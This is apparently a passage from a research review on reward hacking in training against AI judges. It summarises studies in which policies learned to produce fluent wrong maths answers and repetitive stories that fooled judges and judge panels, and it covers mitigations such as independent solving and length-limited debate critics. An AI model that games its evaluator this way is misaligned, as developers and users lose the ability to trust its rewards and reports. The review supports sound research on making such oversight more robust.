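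Two other results from the creative-writing study suggest caution about its ratings. A different, larger Qwen model compared the best outputs from two of the settings and preferred the policy trained without a reasoning judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one of those settings, 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line. Reference ratings that compare one pair of stories at a time can't penalise this repetition across stories. Similarly, over-trained Constitutional AI models could earn reward for using the same reassuring phrase in every reply.

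Training against a more accurate version of a judge did not always produce a better policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy, by the reference's ratings, than a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

Tests with exact answers can reveal changes that a language model's ratings miss. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a generative reward model that had learned only from correct verdicts. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, doubled from 26.5 to 53.1, but its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3. With a reward model that also had to give sound reasons, the Arena-Hard score rose further, to 59.5, and the AIME score fell less, to 64.2. The lower AIME scores don't prove that the gains on Arena-Hard were false, since training on general conversation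 can weaken a model's mathematics for other reasons.

Across the policies in that study, average performance correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the reward model's accuracy on fixed tests, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs for which the reward model gave both the right verdict and a sound reason. The comparison covers few reward models, and their accuracies on one of the tests all lay between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to correlate with performance.

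### Training against a judge when the right answer is known

Mathematics problems avoid the difficulty with model references because software can check the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. In each of two rounds, Zhou trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers, one that it had accepted and one that it had rejected. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

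Accuracy was this low because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning to leave it room for error. With so many wrong answers, most of the pairs probably contained two of them, and the label recorded only which one looked more plausible. When the policy wrote out its reasoning and got about 84% of its answers right, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. The gap has a ceiling:

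acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

A policy that is right 84% of the time can therefore produce a gap of at most 16 points. In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with correct ones, and the gap did not grow.

The errors also misled judges not used in training. After the first round, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 57%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three models did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three models. Agreement between different model families is therefore weak evidence of quality once a policy has trained against a similar judge.

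When the judge was told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Reasoning seems to make the label much more reliable when the judge reaches a conclusion independently. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that software can match, so it would not work directly for an essay.

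Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found reward hacking with much stronger models at Google DeepMind. A Gemini 2.5 Flash policy solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite judged its solutions. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the true answers instead reached 77.3%. Averaging eight verdicts for each reward did not prevent the hacking, which was faster with a weaker judge.

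The team then had the policy also act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. This worked only with a word limit on the critic, which otherwise won almost every time by writing at length.

### The judge's ability or the gap in ability?

If a weaker judge is easier to exploit, the cause could be its ability or how far it lags behind the policy. The difference matters to a developer who plans to keep the same judge while policies improve. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired two small policies with eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge received a GSM8K problem and a solution, and answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning.

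The next table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy. The second column gives the chance that the judge initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Initial skill | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
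|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Judges that were more skilled at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across all 12 combinations, the correlation between a judge's initial skill and how much the policy eventually fooled it was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone was a poor predictor, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave very different results.

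Even the best judge accepted fluent solutions with simple mistakes. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy calculated all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer.

What determines the speed of hacking is less clear. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its policy was fooled sooner, although a larger lead should delay hacking if the lead sets the speed. For example, the smaller policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter one. But 12 combinations of policy and judge were too few to establish statistically whether the lead sets the speed. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about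 judges that are clearly weaker than the policy.

No combination raised average accuracy by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had limited its improvement. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with either reward, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges.

### Direct judges and stored pairs

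Most of these experiments used a judge directly to evaluate the policy's new responses during training. The Meta and Yale study, Raychev and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Wang all did this. Zhou also had the judge label new answers in each round, but turned the verdicts into pairs for DPO. Only *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and Aouad and colleagues studied conventional reward models trained on stored preference data, and neither tested whether the labeller's reasoning made a difference.

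With stored pairs, the labeller's reasoning can improve the labels, but it can't help when the policy later writes something unlike the stored responses. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and its own errors add to the labeller's. The non-reasoning judges in the Meta and Yale study come closest to this case. They learned from a strong reasoning model's scores without seeing its traces, and policies exploited them at every size. Unlike ordinary reward models, though, these judges learned from scores instead of pairs, and the policies trained for 1,200 steps without a drift penalty, which is a demanding test. Lee and colleagues trained policies on AI labels with such a penalty, and those policies still did well with human evaluators.

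Using the judge directly as the reward removes the reward model's errors, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. It also takes more compute, because the judge has to write a trace for every response the policy produces. In the Meta and Yale study, the reasoning judges needed 32 graphics processors, as many as the policy training.
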